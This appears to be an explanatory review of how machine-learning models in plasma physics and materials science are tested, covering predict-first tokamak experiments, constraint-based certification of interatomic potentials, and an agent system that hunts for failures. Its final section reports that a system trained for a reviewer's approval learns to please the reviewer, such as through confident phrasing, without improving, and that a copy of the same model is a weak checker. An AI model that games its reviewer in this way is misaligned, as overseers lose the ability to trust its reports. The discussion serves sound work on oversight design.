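In a predict-first experiment, researchers make their forecast before the discharge, so they can't adjust the model to fit the result. The forecast also can't draw on clues in recorded settings, as IGNITE's forecasts might.

Wang and colleagues studied the ramp-down, the last part of a discharge, when operators lower the plasma current. This often pushes the plasma towards several kinds of instability at once. The team trained a model on 311 ramp-downs, only five of which came from the high-performance plasmas that were their target. The model can simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs a second, so they could use it to train a second program to find settings that avoid disruptions even when the heating or the plasma's shape is slightly off.

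The first experiments showed that the model's assumptions were incomplete. In one discharge, a small error in the distance between the plasma and the inner wall made the plasma so vertically unstable that it disrupted. The team added errors of this kind to the simulations, and a later discharge with similar errors stayed stable.

For the predict-first test, they raised the current from 140 to 170 kiloamperes, a level for which they had no ramp-down data. Even a modest increase can be dangerous. At the JET tokamak, raising the current by about 15 percent increased the share of discharges that disrupted from about 20 to 50 percent. Both TCV attempts ended safely.

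In one of them, the measurements mostly stayed within the predicted range. In the other, a heating beam failed and a tearing instability appeared. The model included neither, and the plasma strayed further from the forecast but still ended safely. Because a plasma can end safely even when the forecast is poor, researchers have to compare the measurements with the forecast as well as check the outcome.

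By the run-count formula, two successes in two attempts are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a disruption probability as high as 78 percent. To show that the probability is below 5 percent, the team would need 59 safe ramp-downs in a row, but the study had only nine discharges, two of which went to fixing old software. Wang and colleagues urge caution about the statistics. Experiments of this kind can show that a model extrapolates at all, but there are too few of them to reveal a rare failure.

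### Certifying interatomic potentials

Exact constraints can reveal rare failures with little computation, and the best evidence for this comes from materials science. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, October 2026) tested 64 learned potentials without comparing them with quantum-mechanical calculations. It checked them against 14 properties that the true energy of a group of atoms must have. For example, rotating the group must not change its energy, moving an atom around a closed loop must take no net work, and three atoms must stop affecting one another as they move far apart.

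For each property, the program measures the deviation d from the exact value and converts it into a score

S = exp(−d/λ)

where λ sets how strict the test is. A perfect score is 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of the 14, so one very bad result pulls it down sharply. A potential called PET-OAM-XL would get 0.75 with an ordinary average but gets 0.11 this way, because it does not treat rotated structures alike. The 64 potentials all report small errors on standard tests, and their overall scores range from 0.95 down to 0.01.

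Three versions of one potential were fine-tuned on the same 572 examples of molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms. The simplest method let all the network's settings change. LoRA kept the original settings and trained a small addition, and the multi-head method also continued training on some of the original data. All three versions were then tested on a crystal of sulfur rings, which was not in the fine-tuning data. Force errors are in electronvolts per ångström.

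| Fine-tuning method | Force error, familiar material | Force error, sulfur crystal | Certification score | Simulation of the sulfur crystal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All settings free | 0.055 | 0.50 | 0.04 | Failed at step 140 |
| LoRA | 0.060 | 0.79 | 0.88 | Completed 10,000 steps |
| Multi-head | 0.151 | 0.58 | 0.99 | Completed 10,000 steps |

The defective version had the smallest force error of the three on both materials. In the simulation, its crystal heated from 300 to 1,960 kelvin within 100 steps, and by step 140 the positions of the atoms were no longer valid numbers. The average error over a few snapshots is a poor guide to such failures, because a simulation feeds each result into the next step and can reach arrangements that no snapshot covers. The certification took 76 seconds and gave the defective version by far the worst score.

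People still need to interpret the overall score. All three models, including the defective one, passed the tests for symmetries that their design guarantees. LoRA had the worst score for smoothness, yet its simulation ran without trouble. This is a single case with three models, so it doesn't establish how often a low score predicts a failed simulation.

A high score is even less conclusive. A good potential must pass, but so does the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple textbook formula for the force between atoms that scores 0.99 and describes most real materials badly.

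### MLIP Detective

Fixed tests find only the failures their designers expected. *MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee et al., 2026) uses agents to search for unexpected ones, again in interatomic potentials. A lead agent reads a potential's benchmark results and proposes a way the potential might fail. It must write down what it expects to see before any testing begins. Several other agents then run simulations with the suspect potential and a few separately trained ones, and at least one of these agents must check whether the failure would matter in practice.

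The lead agent can reject the suspicion or pass it on to a human expert, but it cannot confirm a failure. It must also give more weight to a broken exact constraint, which proves that something is wrong, than to disagreement between potentials, which shows only that at least one of them is wrong. The expert receives a short report, a script that reproduces the problem, input files for the slow calculations, and a table of what each possible result would mean.

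In one search, the agents examined a potential called MACE-MPA-0. It predicted how strongly carbon monoxide sticks to copper to within 0.04 electronvolts of experiment, but the benchmark tested nothing else about this pair. An agent pulled the molecule away from the surface step by step and found an energy barrier of 0.22 electronvolts that none of the comparison potentials had. The researchers then used quantum mechanics to calculate the barrier on a similar path and got 0.022 electronvolts, while the potential gave 0.208.

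In another search, the agents found that the same potential made certain metals repel oxygen and fluorine when they should attract them. The problem appeared in 27 of the 40 combinations where the agents had predicted it and in none of the 72 others. They traced it to the potential's training data, which mixed two incompatible kinds of calculation. Other researchers had already reported this, and the language model may have read about it in training, so the case is weaker evidence of discovery than the copper barrier.

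The instructions tell the agents to suspect the test rather than the potential if every potential shows the same anomaly. That is often right, but potentials with overlapping training data can make the same mistake, and agents following the rule would dismiss it unless it broke an exact constraint. The agents also seldom looked for kinds of failure that their written guidelines didn't mention. Okuno and colleagues report only a few searches and no comparison with random tests or an expert's search, so it isn't clear how much the agents add.

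A plasma version could search IGNITE's forecasts for impossible jumps in energy or changes in heating that have no effect. The expert's job would be harder, because no slow calculation can determine what a real plasma would have done.

### One general model as user and checker

The agents in MLIP Detective all run on Claude Opus models, so the same general model proposes a failure, designs the tests and judges the results. This arrangement seems to work because very little depends on the model's opinion. Simulations produce the numbers, the agent must commit itself before seeing them, and a person gives the verdict.

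A check is much weaker when it is only another reading by the same model. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10 percent of its answers. A checker with unrelated weaknesses might miss a fifth of the mistakes, so 2 percent of all answers would be wrong and get through. A copy of the agent might miss four fifths because it misreads the same tool description in the same way, and 8 percent would get through. A fresh session removes the influence of the earlier conversation but not the model's weaknesses. A general model from another company probably shares fewer of them.

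Training can make this worse. Ding and colleagues warn that when developers train or select a system for its reviewer's approval, it learns whatever the reviewer favours, such as confident phrasing. The system and reviewer then agree more often, but the answers don't improve. Of the nine systems in the survey that ran a complete research loop, only one had its results validated by a physical experiment within the loop, and it predates language-model agents.

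One general model can reasonably do both jobs when something outside it decides whether the answer passes. It can run the disruption predictor for the physicist, state in advance which result would count against her plan, and start the slower simulation. The harness can then compare the two results against a limit she has set. There is no such outside test for whether the model chose the right tool or understood what she meant by "stable", so she has to judge that herself.

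She can do this only if she sees more than the final answer. In an experiment described by Ding and colleagues, a coding agent never completed a whole task when people gave it feedback after seeing only its output. It began to make progress once the feedback could draw on the code. For a plasma forecast, the equivalent of the code is a record of the exact inputs, which would show her, for example, that the agent had started the extra heating at the wrong time.
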